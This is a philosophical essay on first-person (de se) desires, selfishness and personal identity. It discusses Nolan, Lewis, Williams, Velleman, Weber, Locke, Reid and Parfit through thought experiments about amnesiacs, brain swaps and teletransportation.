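In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) imagines two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards. Each learns that he is either D or E, that D faces hours of painful surgery, and that E will probably recover smoothly. Each wants not to be D, and E gets what he wants while D doesn't. But this can't be a desire that D not be D, which is impossible, or that E not be D, which is guaranteed.

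One could reply that D's desire does have an impossible content. D would then want the same thing as a deranged logician who bears him a grudge and hopes that D is not D, and reporting the two desires in the same words would be misleading but not false. Nolan allows that reports of desires are messy. But he points out that D's state motivates D differently from any state we would describe without the first person, and a theory of desire has to account for that difference somehow.

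In a version with a prize, the laboratory keeps two exactly similar agents in exactly similar rooms at opposite ends of a symmetrical building. It has one concert ticket, worth 6 units of welfare to whoever gets it. Whichever agent gets the ticket, the outcome can be described by saying that one of two exactly similar agents has a ticket and the other has none. A ranking of whole worlds that uses only qualitative facts therefore cannot put either outcome above the other, so it cannot represent an agent's hope that it will be the one to get the ticket.

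Suppose the laboratory's records call one agent Ash and the other Birch, but neither agent has seen the records. The two outcomes no longer have to tie, because a ranking can now put Ash's getting the ticket above Birch's. Each agent fills in a form saying where the ticket should go, and the laboratory will draw one form at random and carry it out. An agent's choice matters only if its own form is drawn, so it can value each option on that assumption. Each agent thinks it is equally likely to be Ash or Birch.

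| Instruction on the form | Expected value if the goal is that Ash gets the ticket | Expected value if the goal is to get the ticket oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Send the ticket to Ash | 6 | 3 |
| Send the ticket to Birch | 0 | 3 |
| Send the ticket to this room | 3 | 6 |

An agent that wants Ash to have the ticket should write "Ash", and if that agent is Birch, it gives the ticket away. A selfish agent that doesn't know which name is its own has no reason to prefer either name, so it should write "this room".

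An agent might identify the recipient by a description, wanting the ticket to go to whoever's form the laboratory draws. This agent would also write "this room", as a selfish agent would. If a technician then announces that the other room's form was drawn and the ticket is going there, the first agent should be pleased and the selfish agent disappointed. So the description matches selfishness only as long as the agent's own form is drawn.

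None of this settles whether the first person belongs to the *content* of the desire. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, Robert Stalnaker holds that we need centred worlds to characterise states such as belief, but that the contents of those states are ordinary propositions. Perry's distinction between what someone believes and the state in which they believe it would allow a similar treatment of desire. On either view, a theorist could say that Ash wants the same thing whether it wants "Ash" or "me" to have the ticket, but wants it in different ways. The theorist would still need something centred to explain why the two columns of the table differ.

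### Desires that leave oneself out

Lewis wanted a single account of all desires, including those that don't seem to be about the person who has them. In his view, wanting it to be warm is wanting to live in a warm world. He compared a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town, and concluded that both want to be somewhere nice.

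Nolan thinks this gets the crusader wrong. The translation causes little trouble for belief, because anyone who believes that snow is white does live in a world where snow is white. But people also have preferences among worlds in which they never exist. Nolan asks us to compare two worlds in which he is never conceived. In one, his parents discover that they cannot have children and are happy together anyway. In the other, somebody kidnaps them and tortures them to death six months before he would have been conceived. He much prefers the first world. But on Lewis's account, his desire is to *be* someone whose parents do well. He isn't anyone in either world, so the account implies that he has no preference between them.

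The wish never to have been born is similarly hard for Lewis to represent. He would need a set of possible individuals who are absent from their own worlds, and there are none. He can represent the wish to stop existing, because plenty of possible individuals stop existing. Nolan invents a character, Sadsack, who wants above all never to have existed but also prefers that the Axis lose the Second World War in worlds without him.

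A defender of Lewis can still argue that our preferences about worlds without us might never affect what we do, because we know that we exist whenever we make a decision. Nolan replies that these preferences can affect what we regret and how we feel about our parents, and might even affect what we buy, if a swindler offered to go back in time and erase us. He also guesses that someone who merely wants to live in a world without poverty would be readier to accept a guarantee of never meeting a poor person than someone who wants there to be no poverty. As he acknowledges, this is a hunch about which desires tend to go together. It is the weakest part of his case, but the example of the parents doesn't depend on it.

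Ninan suggests a technical fix, which he admits is somewhat artificial: add a "null individual" to every world, so that there is something to mark even where the person is missing. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, offers a better solution, which distinguishes having a property *in* a world from having it *at* a world. Sadsack can have a property in a world only if he exists there, but he has it at a world as long as the world, considered from outside, is as the property represents it for him. He therefore has the property of non-existence at every world that lacks him, and those are the worlds where his desire is satisfied.

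Turner makes this precise by combining the property with the person to get a proposition. Combining non-existence with Sadsack gives the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist, and he has non-existence at exactly the worlds where that proposition is true. The property of being such that there is world peace gives the same proposition, that there is world peace, whether it is combined with Turner, you or anyone else.

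I think this repair gives all desires the same form, but it also concedes Nolan's point about the crusader. It makes no difference whom we combine with the property of being such that there is no avoidable misery, but it matters a great deal whom we combine with the property of living in a better part of town. Nolan doesn't deny that some desires are *de se*, and his amnesiacs are a good example. He shows that we shouldn't read the self into every desire. A theory of selfishness needs this result, because otherwise selfish desires would have nothing to contrast with.

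### Whose desire it is and whom it is for

Lewis treats every desire as a desire to have some property oneself. An egoist might infer that every desire is self-regarding, but this does not follow. Joseph Butler described an older version of the mistake, which Moran quotes. It holds that every affection is self-love because the affection and the pleasure of gratifying it are both a man's own. Butler replies that on this usage no creature could act from anything other than self-love, and that people actually use the word to distinguish some motives from others.

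The egoist has again confused the subject of a desire with its object. Lewis does include the subject in the description of the object, but this doesn't help the egoist. Suppose an agent wants its neighbour to thrive. Lewis would say the agent wants to have the property of being such that its neighbour thrives. If the agent's own life improves and the neighbour's stays the same, the agent is no closer to having that property. The agent is therefore not a beneficiary of its own goal, even though it appears in the statement of the goal.

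Moran distinguishes this *conceptual* egoism, the view that no other kind of motive is conceivable, from two other claims. Empirical egoism is the claim that people in fact always act for their own gratification, and rational egoism is the claim that they have reason to do nothing else. Separating subject from object refutes only the conceptual claim. An empirical egoist can still say, in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, that I help Peter only to end the unpleasant state that the sight of his suffering puts me in. Some helpers may be like that, and they would presumably be just as content to forget about Peter. But it would take a great deal of evidence to show that all helpers are. Moran also cites David Hume's observation that people sacrifice much of their own ease and safety for revenge. If someone can want another person's harm for its own sake, it seems arbitrary to say that nobody can want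 another person's good for its own sake.

Not every desire *de se* is selfish. I might want to be the person who donates a kidney to my brother, and want this entirely for his sake. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett proposes that desires differ in their "targets", the people for whose sake we have them, as well as in their objects. A parent who wants a child to win an award may want this for the child's sake or for the parent's own. To want a concert selfishly, then, an agent must want to be the one who hears it, and must want this for the agent's own sake.

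### A selfish goal written out

Nolan notes that Lewis's full theory doesn't simply sort possible individuals into wanted and unwanted. It assigns each of them a value, as a ranking of outcomes requires. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, applies the same theory to economics, where Amartya Sen had drawn attention to preferences that depend on who is choosing. Ferrante argues that the standard approach can accommodate these preferences if their content includes the chooser. For an agent *i* at a time *t* in a world *w*, we can write a selfish goal as

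**U(w, i, t) = Σ c(s) × welfare(s),**

where the sum runs over all the stages *s* in *w* that are later than *t*. The welfare of a stage is how well things go for it. The weight *c(s)* says whether the stage counts and how much, with 0 for a stage that doesn't count at all.

The weight is relative to the centre, so *c(s)* is short for "the weight that *s* has for *i* at *t*". This is essential to selfishness, because if every agent gave the same weight to the same stages, the formula would describe a goal they all shared, such as the general happiness or the happiness of Ash. Two selfish agents use the same rule for assigning weights but apply it from different centres, so I give my later stages a high weight and you give them a low one.

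Suppose the agent with the 100 credits would get 4 units of welfare from a dinner tonight, and whoever attends a concert tomorrow would get 6. Everything else is equal. The agent could buy the dinner for itself, or a concert ticket for either whoever wakes up in its room or a stranger.

| Weights | Dinner tonight | Concert for the waker | Concert for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight 1, waker 1, stranger 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
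| Tonight 1, waker ½, stranger 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tonight 1, waker 0, stranger 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The agent saves for the waker if it gives the waker full weight, and buys the dinner if it gives the waker half weight or none. It might give half weight because it cares less about tomorrow than about tonight, even though it is certain that the waker is itself, or because it thinks the waker only partly counts as itself. The formula combines persistence and concern into a single number, so nobody could tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

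"I" and "now" supply only *i* and *t*. The agent, the time and the agent's clarity about who it is are the same in every row of the table. Only the weights differ, and no rule for using "I" could determine which weights the agent should adopt. They have to be based on something else, such as a theory of what makes a later being the same individual, or a view about which later beings deserve the agent's concern.

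The welfare term also needs outside information, since a concert's value to the waker depends on whether the waker still likes music. Moran cites a similar remark by the political philosopher John Rawls, that a perfect altruist can fulfil his desire only if someone else has desires of their own. If two agents each wanted only for the other to get what it wanted, neither would have anything to do.

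The sum simplifies in other ways too. It works only if we can measure welfare, and it leaves out the order of good and bad days, although many people would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse. It also gives a value of 0 to a tomorrow in which nobody who counts wakes up, so not waking ranks below a day with a concert and above a day of pain, which is roughly how the music lover saw it.

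### What "I will hear the concert tomorrow" requires

An agent that saves for itself presumably expects to be at the concert and thinks "I will hear it tomorrow". This thought is harder to represent with centred worlds than "I am making a mess", because Lewis takes the marked individual to be a stage, and tonight's stage will not exist tomorrow to hear the concert.

He solves this by looking at what the stage is related to. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* explains that, in his view, people consider their prospects from the perspective of a stage, so someone who wonders whether they will survive a battle is wondering about later stages. The agent's thought then ascribes to tonight's stage the property of being suitably related to a later stage that hears the concert. We can call this the goal's *tracing relation*, since the agent uses it to get from the stage it is now to the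 later stages that count. The tracing relation may or may not be identity between lasting individuals.

Ninan instead marks an individual that lasts. "I will hear the concert" is then true at a centred world if the marked individual hears the concert there tomorrow, and the thought doesn't have to involve stages. His reason comes from a case discussed by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Surgeons will transplant the two halves of my brain into two different bodies. One patient will wake up in a green room and the other in a red room. When I imagine this from the inside, there seem to be three ways it could go: I wake up and see green, I wake up and see red, or I never wake up. Yet the physical facts and everyone's psychology are the same in all three.

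On Ninan's view, I have imagined three *centred* worlds. They represent three ways for me to be, and they may differ only in which individual is marked. If I had imagined three possible worlds instead, then possible worlds could be physically exactly alike and still differ in what happened to me. That conflicts with physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the others. It would also mean that observers could scan and interview the patient before the operation and both people afterwards, and still have no way of finding out which outcome had occurred.

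This only works if there is something to mark each time. Ninan therefore supposes that three individuals share one body before the operation. One goes on to the green room, one to the red room, and one ceases to exist. For readers who think this is too many individuals for one body, he sketches an alternative, though he admits he has not worked out the details. We mark a function instead of an individual, and the function picks out an object at each time. It might pick out the original person tonight and the patient in the green room tomorrow, even if these are numerically different people. "I will see green" could then be true even though, strictly speaking, the person who sees green is somebody else.

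Ninan considers the objection that several outcomes also seem possible from the outside. We can tell a story in which a man called Sam wakes up relieved in the green room, and another in which Sam never wakes up and two new people do. Ninan replies that many philosophers, including some who believe that survival is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, find such differences compelling only in the first person. Anyone who disagrees, he says, still has theoretical grounds for giving up the judgement about Sam. These grounds will persuade people who are more confident that physicalism is true and that there are no undetectable facts about survival than they are about what seems possible for Sam.

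Even if Ninan is right, the agent can't use his account to work out whom to save for. If three individuals share its body tonight, examining itself more closely won't help it choose between them, because for now they also share the same thoughts. The same problem arises if we mark a function instead, since many functions start from tonight's agent and lead to different people tomorrow. The weights in the formula are also more flexible. A lasting individual or a function of Ninan's kind leads to at most one of the two patients, so no single thought of the form "I will wake up and hear the concert" covers them both, but *c* can give full weight to each.

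## Whether imagining an experience from the inside settles who will have it

The agent with the 100 credits still needs a way to tell which waker, if any, to save for. It could picture tomorrow's concert from a seat in the hall and ask whose evening it can look forward to from the inside. People seem to identify their own future selves this way. In one of Weber's examples, I can dread having my own teeth drilled tomorrow, but I can't dread having my daughter's teeth drilled in the same way, however much I worry about her. Perhaps an agent's future self is whoever will have the experiences it can anticipate from the inside, in which case anticipation would be the tracing relation that a selfish goal needs.

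### One operation, two stories

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, tells two stories about the same operation, and we anticipate having the experiences of a different person in each. In the exchange story, two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. The person in B's body then has A's character and apparent memories, and the person in A's body has B's. Before the operation, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose, on selfish grounds, who should get what.

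Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim will remember making A's choice and will complain that this is what he was trying to avoid. Or suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in A's body, and the experimenter agrees. The person tortured in B's body will have to admit that he chose this, and will wish he hadn't. Either way, it looks as if A has moved to B's body. If A had hoped the operation would rid him of his anxieties, the person in B's body would report that he still had them. So A should apparently identify himself with his memories and character rather than his body.

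In Williams's torture story, somebody tells me that he is going to torture me tomorrow, and I am frightened. He adds that by then I will have forgotten his warning and everything else I now remember, and will have a different set of apparent memories, which he will copy from the brain of another living person. I am still frightened. Torture would hurt even if I went mad and believed that I was George IV. Williams suggests that the fear rests on the principle that no psychological state I may be in tomorrow rules out my feeling pain, except a state like unconsciousness, in which I can't feel pain at all. Pain hardly depends on character or belief, but some fears do depend on character. If I am terrified of heights but learn that I will lose this terror before I find myself on a mountain, I no longer have the same reason to be afraid.

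Yet the torture story describes half of the exchange. In the exchange story, A seemed to leave his body when his memories did, but in the torture story I expect to stay in my body and suffer.

One could object that the torture story leaves out the person in B's body, who is the very person A should be afraid for. Williams replies with a series of operations, each followed by torture for the person in A's body:

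1. The operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It also gives him false memories, which fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit an actual person, B.
5. The experimenter produces them by copying information from B's brain, and leaves B as he was.
6. He does the same in the other direction too, so that B's body gets A's character and memories.

A has reason to fear pain that comes after amnesia. If losing all his memories doesn't remove that reason, it is hard to see why gaining new ones would, even if they resemble somebody else's or came from that person's brain. Completing the exchange adds a change in B's body but leaves what happens in A's the same.

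Defenders of the exchange story can say that completing the exchange brings A back, in B's body. But the person in A's body is exactly the same whether the experimenter copies in one direction or both. If he isn't A after the full exchange, he isn't A after the one-way copy either, and after the one-way copy nobody else has a better claim to be A. So A must have stopped existing by the time of the one-way copy, although he apparently survived amnesia, and defenders have to say at which step in between this happened.

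Williams thinks that calling these borderline cases, where nobody has to draw a line, may satisfy an onlooker but is useless to A. If I know that one of five people will get hurt, I can feel a mixture of fear and hope, because it will turn out either to be me or not to be. When it is undecidable whether the victim will be me, there is no such outcome to wait for. I can't settle the question by trying to imagine the pain from the inside, because imagining it that way already treats the victim as me, and deciding that I can't already treats him as somebody else. Settling it by convention would be worse still. Lawyers may have to decide who owns a piece of property after a complicated series of changes, but A can't sensibly stop dreading an injury because people have a reason to give his name to someone else.

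### What the two stories establish

Williams ends up unsure which choice would be wise. He leans towards the view that a person stays with their body, partly because the exchange is artificially neat. The experimenter could have stopped at the one-way copy or gone on to make two people with A's memories, but chose the operation that we would most readily call a change of bodies. Williams suggests that, until someone shows what is wrong with the principle about pain, A should perhaps direct the torture to B's body, though he calls this "risky".

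The stories show that what we are ready to anticipate depends on how someone describes the operation, but not that a person stays with their body. *Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan 2021) demonstrates this with another first-person story. Someone tells me that he is going to torture me tomorrow. He says that overnight, a procedure will move me into an unfamiliar body with my memories and character intact, while the person who now has that body will wake up in mine and get a reward. I can follow this prediction just as easily, and it frightens me just as much. So I can imagine the operation from the inside either as staying with my body or as leaving it.

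Ninan concludes that these first-person judgements, if they support any theory, support what Parfit called the *simple view* rather than a bodily or psychological theory. On the simple view, facts about identity are independent of both bodily and psychological continuity. If I could undergo this operation and stay in my body, and could also undergo it and leave, then the facts about bodies, brains and psychology don't determine which happens. Ninan doesn't endorse the simple view, because the judgements may be false and the exchange story counts against it. He reports that Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler take the conflict to show that our judgements about such cases are unreliable, and that Ted Sider takes it to show that there is no fact about which kind of continuity makes a person the same.

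Whichever reading is right, the agent in Room 12 can no longer use its simple method, because it faces one actual operation and can picture itself coming out of it in either of two bodies.

### Being Napoleon without becoming him

Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, explains why it is so easy to imagine someone else's experience from the inside. He borrows an example from another essay by Williams, in which someone imagines being Napoleon. Velleman pictures the field at Austerlitz as Napoleon saw it, and imagines the noise of the battle and the feel of the tunic under Napoleon's hand. He has imagined something about Napoleon but nothing about himself, so he hasn't imagined that the two men are identical.

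In the sentence "I am imagining that I am Napoleon", "I" seems to refer to the same person both times. On Velleman's analysis, the second "I" stands in for the "I" in a remark within the imagined scene, "I am Napoleon", which is spoken by Napoleon. Velleman calls Napoleon the *notional subject* of the image, the person we think of as occupying its point of view. The *actual subject* is whoever is doing the imagining.

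A person can also deliberately imagine that he is someone else. Velleman could imagine that he is Napoleon by supposing that doctors froze Napoleon at birth, thawed him in 1952 and handed him to an unsuspecting Mrs Velleman. But he can picture Austerlitz through Napoleon's eyes without any such story. Similarly, a patient who "anticipates" waking after brain surgery may only be picturing the recovery room through the eyes of whoever will wake there. The agent can also picture the concert from a stranger's seat, and that picture might be exactly the one it would form of its own evening.

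Something must then distinguish looking forward to an experience from merely imagining it. According to Stokes (2011), in *Uniting the perspectival subject*, images of the past and future imply a notional subject, but nothing in the images themselves refers to the actual subject.

### Thoughts that find their own subject

Velleman's solution begins with memory. In his example, he has a visual memory of a desolate field and believes he somehow inherited it from Napoleon, but it actually comes from a battle re-enactment he attended on Breed's Hill in 1976. The "I" of the memory is the man who stood on Breed's Hill, whatever Velleman believes, because the image came from that man's experience. To imagine being Napoleon, by contrast, he must first choose Napoleon and then assign him the point of view. He therefore regards memory as genuinely first-personal and imagining being Napoleon as a pretence.

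Some thoughts about the future work like memory in reverse. If I intend to post a letter tomorrow, I store the intention tonight, and someone will have it tomorrow and act on it. I needn't specify who, because the intention is for whoever has it then. An anticipation can refer to its subject in a similar way if I expect it to leave traces in that person's mind. I may picture a pain as it will feel to a mind that my picturing it has helped to prepare. Velleman remarks that to imagine a pain in this way is already to brace for it, which may partly explain why it matters to me more than other people's pain.

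He calls the relation between me and such a subject *selfhood*, and distinguishes it from being the same person. In his view, what we mainly want from survival is that there will be someone we can now think of as "me" in this unselfconscious way. He doesn't claim that we think of all our imagined futures this way. When I merely picture the later life of the person with my name, I may be doing only what I do when I picture Napoleon's life.

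An ordinary night is no problem for this account. The agent goes to bed intending to spend the credits on a concert, and whoever wakes with that intention is the one it had in mind. But if the laboratory makes two copies, both will wake with the intention, and the thought will no longer have a single subject. The agent would have to pick one copy before taking up that copy's point of view, and Velleman thinks that with this "one thought too many" the agent would lose a kind of intimacy with its own future. Each copy could still look back on tonight as "mine" without having to choose. In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) builds on such discrepancies, arguing that forward-looking tests of identity can give different results from backward-looking ones.

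### What dread claims, and how it can be wrong

On Velleman's account, an agent can be on first-personal terms with someone without claiming to be identical to them. In *Will it be me?*, Stokes argues that concern for oneself does involve such a claim. When I dread tomorrow's pain, the sufferer appears to me as myself before I have any theory of identity. Stokes adds that we can take a present-tense view of the self or an implicitly timeless one. The identity claims in present-tense experience differ from those people reach through metaphysical reasoning, and he advises against always preferring one kind or forcing both into a single account.

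This seems a fair description of dread, which doesn't feel like sympathy for someone whose point of view I have borrowed. But I can dread an experience that someone else will have. Weber imagines being brainwashed into believing that he is Joe Biden and then hearing on the news that Biden will have a flu shot tomorrow. He pictures the needle from the inside and winces, and he would be terrified if he learned that Biden was allergic to the vaccine. Like anybody feeling dread, he would think of the sufferer as himself, but Biden will get the injection. The two stories about the machine raise the same difficulty, since each produces dread for a different body. An agent with one ticket to buy can't act on both fears, and the dread itself doesn't show which is correct.

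### Anticipating, being the same person, and caring

Weber concludes, as Velleman does, that one can anticipate experiences somebody else will have, but he disputes how an anticipation gets its subject. If I picture tomorrow's visit to the dentist and add the thought that the patient will be me, my dread doesn't become a pretence. Some anticipations also leave no trace. A pianist may look forward to playing a Bach fugue, then become so absorbed in playing it that the earlier anticipation has no effect on the performance. Velleman could reply that the pianist is only imagining a later part of his life, which would make the dispute partly about the word "anticipate". That reply is much less convincing for the torture story. Wiping the victim's mind removes every trace of his fear, but beforehand he is surely doing more than someone who pretends to be Napoleon.

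Weber also thinks that someone about to divide can anticipate each successor's experiences, one at a time. If I know that only one of them will have "Lefty" tattooed on his arm, I can picture waking up and finding that tattoo. The picture and my beliefs together determine whose experience I am anticipating, so I don't have to decide that separately.

On Weber's own account, I anticipate an experience when I imagine it from the inside, take it to lie in my future, and assume that it is *phenomenally continuous* with my present experience. Two experiences are phenomenally continuous if they belong to one stream of consciousness, in which each moment runs into the next, like the phases of a long note on a flute. To explain how a stream can continue after a night's sleep, Weber adopts a proposal from Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne: today's stream continues yesterday's if the brain that produced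 both could have filled the gap with one unbroken stream. He explains the torture story by saying that we follow the victim through the loss of his memories because we tacitly assume that his stream of consciousness continues.

But we can make the same assumption when we follow Ninan's victim into a new body. Whether it is true in either case depends on what the machine does to the stream, and we can't learn that by picturing tomorrow's pain.

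Weber accepts that anticipation can mislead us about whom to care for. Given his beliefs, the man who thinks he is Biden is being reasonable when he is prudentially concerned about the injection, but he has no actual reason to be. Anticipation shows that the concern is correct only when it is "informed", meaning that the assumption of continuity is true. We can also have reason to care about experiences we can't anticipate. Someone blind from birth who will wake up with full sight can't imagine what seeing will be like, but she should still care about how tomorrow goes for her.

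These cases rule out the most direct way of using anticipation in a selfish goal, which is to give a weight of 1 to every later stage whose experiences the agent can anticipate and 0 to the rest. Under this rule, the brainwashed man would provide for Biden, and the blind woman would give no weight to the mornings she spends looking at things. The agent could restrict the rule to stages that it anticipates correctly, but then it would need to know what makes an anticipation correct. On Weber's account, this is the continuity of a stream of consciousness, a tracing relation that the agent has to assume before it can anticipate anything. Anticipation therefore can't supply that relation.

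Velleman's account comes closer to linking the agent to a particular future person, because an intention connects tonight's agent to whoever wakes up with it. But the intention persists because the waker's mind preserves what tonight's agent stored, regardless of what the agent pictured. This is a psychological connection between two stages, like the memory of an experience, and it would hold even if the agent fell asleep without thinking about tomorrow.

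## Psychological continuity as the test for a future self

An intention that lasts overnight is one link between tonight's agent and whoever wakes up. In *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), John Locke proposed that a similar link, consciousness of the past, makes a later person the same as an earlier one. He defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". A person does this by being conscious of its thoughts and actions, so the same person extends as far back as the same consciousness does. On this view, if Locke remembered seeing Noah's flood just as he remembered seeing the Thames flood the previous winter, he would be the person who saw both, whatever body or soul that person had at the time.

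Locke distinguishes the person from the "man", the living human animal. In his example, the soul of a prince, with all its memories, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. The person in that body is now the prince and is accountable only for what the prince did, but the neighbours still see the man they have always known.

Locke also ties persistence to concern. He thinks a self cares about itself as far as its consciousness extends, because it feels pleasure and pain. In his example, if my little finger were cut off and my consciousness went with it, the finger would be me. It would care about what the whole body did yesterday but have no special interest in what happened to the rest of the body today. Locke calls "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit, and he bases this use on each conscious being's desire for its own happiness. He argues that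 punishing me for a deed I could never be conscious of having done would be no different from creating me miserable.

Under this test, the agent with the 100 credits should save them for whoever will remember tonight. The agent can't remember tomorrow, so it has to judge whether the one who wakes will remember tonight.

### The boy, the officer and the general

Locke's rule gives contradictory answers about people who forget their lives in stages, as the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785. In Reid's *Memory* (2006, a modernised text), a boy gets a beating at school for robbing an orchard. He becomes a brave officer who captures an enemy standard in his first battle, and late in life he becomes a general. When he took the standard he still remembered the beating. As a general he remembers taking the standard, but he has completely forgotten the beating. Reid then reasons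 as follows:

1. The officer remembers the beating, so by Locke's rule he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. Identity is transitive: if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. So the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general doesn't remember the beating, so by Locke's rule he is not the same person as the boy.

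Lines 3 and 4 can't both be true. The trouble is that identity is transitive and remembering is not.

Jonathan Bennett, who prepared the modernised text, thinks Reid was uncharitable. Locke may have meant only that memory is enough to make someone the same person, and may have taken the transitivity of identity for granted. In that case line 4 doesn't follow. But this reading is hard to reconcile with what Locke writes about forgetting. He holds that whatever I can't recollect belongs to me no more than if somebody else had done it. He imagines a man objecting that he did certain things even though he has permanently forgotten them, and replies that the man's "I" then refers only to the human animal. So Locke seems to accept line 4, and he has no obvious way of rejecting the other three.

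In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) repairs Locke's rule by allowing memory to work through intermediaries. I have a direct memory connection to someone twenty years ago if I can now remember having some of that person's experiences. We have *continuity* of memory if an overlapping chain of such connections joins us. The general remembers the officer's victory, and the officer remembered the boy's beating, so a chain joins the general to the boy. Continuity is transitive, because a chain from the general to the officer and a chain from the officer to the boy make one longer chain. Continuity also allows for small lapses. Parfit can't remember putting on his shirt this morning, so Locke's rule implies that somebody else put it on, but a chain of memories still joins Parfit to the person who did.

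### Remembering without presupposing who remembers

Butler had a different objection, which chains don't answer. In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed*, he says it is self-evident that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". On one reading, he means that people can, by definition, remember only their own experiences. If the general has a vivid impression of stealing apples, it counts as a memory only if he was the thief. We would then have to settle whether he was the thief before we could say that he remembers the theft, so memory couldn't explain what makes him the same person as the thief.

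Sydney Shoemaker's answer was to replace memory with a wider concept, *quasi-memory*, which leaves open whose experience it was. In Parfit's version, I have an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if

- I seem to remember having an experience,
- someone did have this experience, and
- my apparent memory causally depends, in the right kind of way, on that past experience.

Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. Parfit illustrates quasi-memories of someone else's experiences with Jane, who agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a white church in Venice and a flash of lightning that forked and struck both the bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tug. Jane has never been to Italy, but Paul goes there often, remembers the lightning, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude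 that she is quasi-remembering how the lightning looked to Paul.

Nobody would say that one or two quasi-memories of Paul's experiences make Jane the same person as Paul, so Parfit requires overlapping chains of very many such links. He also has to describe the right kind of cause without mentioning identity, or his account would be circular. That looks feasible for memory, since we can describe how an experience leaves a trace in a brain, and how the trace later produces an image, without asking whose brain it is. Intentions raise the same problem, because people can ordinarily intend only their own actions, but Parfit holds that intentions can be redescribed in a similar way. *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* likewise advises great suspicion of any claim that the circularity is unavoidable.

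Butler may instead have meant that when we remember, we are directly aware of a lasting subject beyond a series of connected states. Parfit replies, with Locke and Kant, that we couldn't tell such a subject from a series of subjects, each passing its memories to the next. Reid thought that Locke had mistaken our evidence of identity for identity itself, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. Quasi-memory shows that explaining identity by memory need not be circular, but it doesn't refute Reid's view.

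### Parfit's definitions

Memory is only one of the ways in which a person's mental life hangs together, and Parfit builds the others into his account. His terms are these:

- A *direct connection* holds between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. It also holds when someone continues to have a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature.
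- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct connections. Between me today and me yesterday there might be several thousand, or only one.
- *Strong connectedness* is the holding of enough direct connections. Parfit doubts that we can define "enough" precisely. But he claims that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
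- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.
- *Relation R* is psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause.

An earlier paper, Parfit (1973), also counted the relation between different expressions of a lasting character trait.

An agent can be psychologically continuous with a past self to which it is no longer strongly connected, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an agent has 1,000 memories, beliefs, desires and so on each evening, and that by the next evening it has replaced a tenth of them, old and new alike. If this is normal, 900 connections hold over a normal day, and strong connectedness requires at least half that many, or 450. After *n* days, 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ of the original items are left, which is about 478 after seven days and 430 after eight. The agent is therefore strongly connected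 to itself seven days ago but not eight days ago. Yet 900 connections join each day to the next, so the agent is psychologically continuous with itself years ago. Strong connectedness is not transitive, for the same reason that remembering is not, so Parfit uses continuity rather than connectedness as his criterion of identity. He nevertheless considers connectedness more important, both in theory and in practice.

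Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if the two are psychologically continuous, no different person is also continuous with the earlier one, and the continuity has the right kind of cause. The second condition rules out cases with two replicas. The *Narrow* version of the criterion allows only the normal cause, the *Wide* version allows any reliable cause, and the *Widest* version allows any cause.

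Parfit uses a climbing accident to explain why the ordinary concept of memory requires a normal cause. A fall knocks me unconscious, and my companion later tells me what he shouted just before it. Years afterwards I seem to remember hearing the shout. I did hear it, but people never remember their last few moments before such a blow. My impression is accurate, but it isn't a memory because it comes from what he told me.

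### The teletransporter

Parfit tests the three versions on an imaginary journey to Mars. I press a button, and a scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in my body while destroying my brain and body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The person who steps out seems to remember pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from my morning shave. Parfit calls him my Replica.

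The Replica has all my memories, intentions and traits, so only the cause is in dispute. The Narrow version requires the normal cause of psychological continuity, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so on that version I die when I press the button. Anyone who thinks that a person goes where enough of their living brain goes will agree. On the Wide version, any reliable cause is enough, so I arrive on Mars because the machine is reliable. On the Widest version, I would arrive even if the machine usually failed and happened to work this once.

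Parfit prefers the wider versions and argues for them by analogy. Suppose someone who has gone blind gets artificial eyes that send the same electrical patterns along the optic nerve as natural eyes would. Even if we refused to call this seeing because its cause isn't normal, it would be just as good as seeing for finding out what is in front of us and for enjoying the view. Parfit thinks continuity with an abnormal cause is likewise just as good as the ordinary kind, whether or not we call it survival.

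The analogy with artificial eyes works only if what we want from survival resembles what we want from sight. Artificial eyes provide the information and pleasure of seeing, which leaves little to object to. The traveller may object that he wanted to be on Mars himself, and that the person who arrived is someone else who remembers wanting this. Butler would agree, because he thought that a person's identity requires the same substance throughout. He argued that if tomorrow's person is merely someone like me who takes my place, I have no more interest in what happens to that person than in what happens to anyone else. Parfit instead claims that Relation R is what matters, even where it doesn't amount to identity. However, Parfit (1987) admits that he would find it hard to believe that he had no reason for concern at the prospect of being replaced by a Replica.

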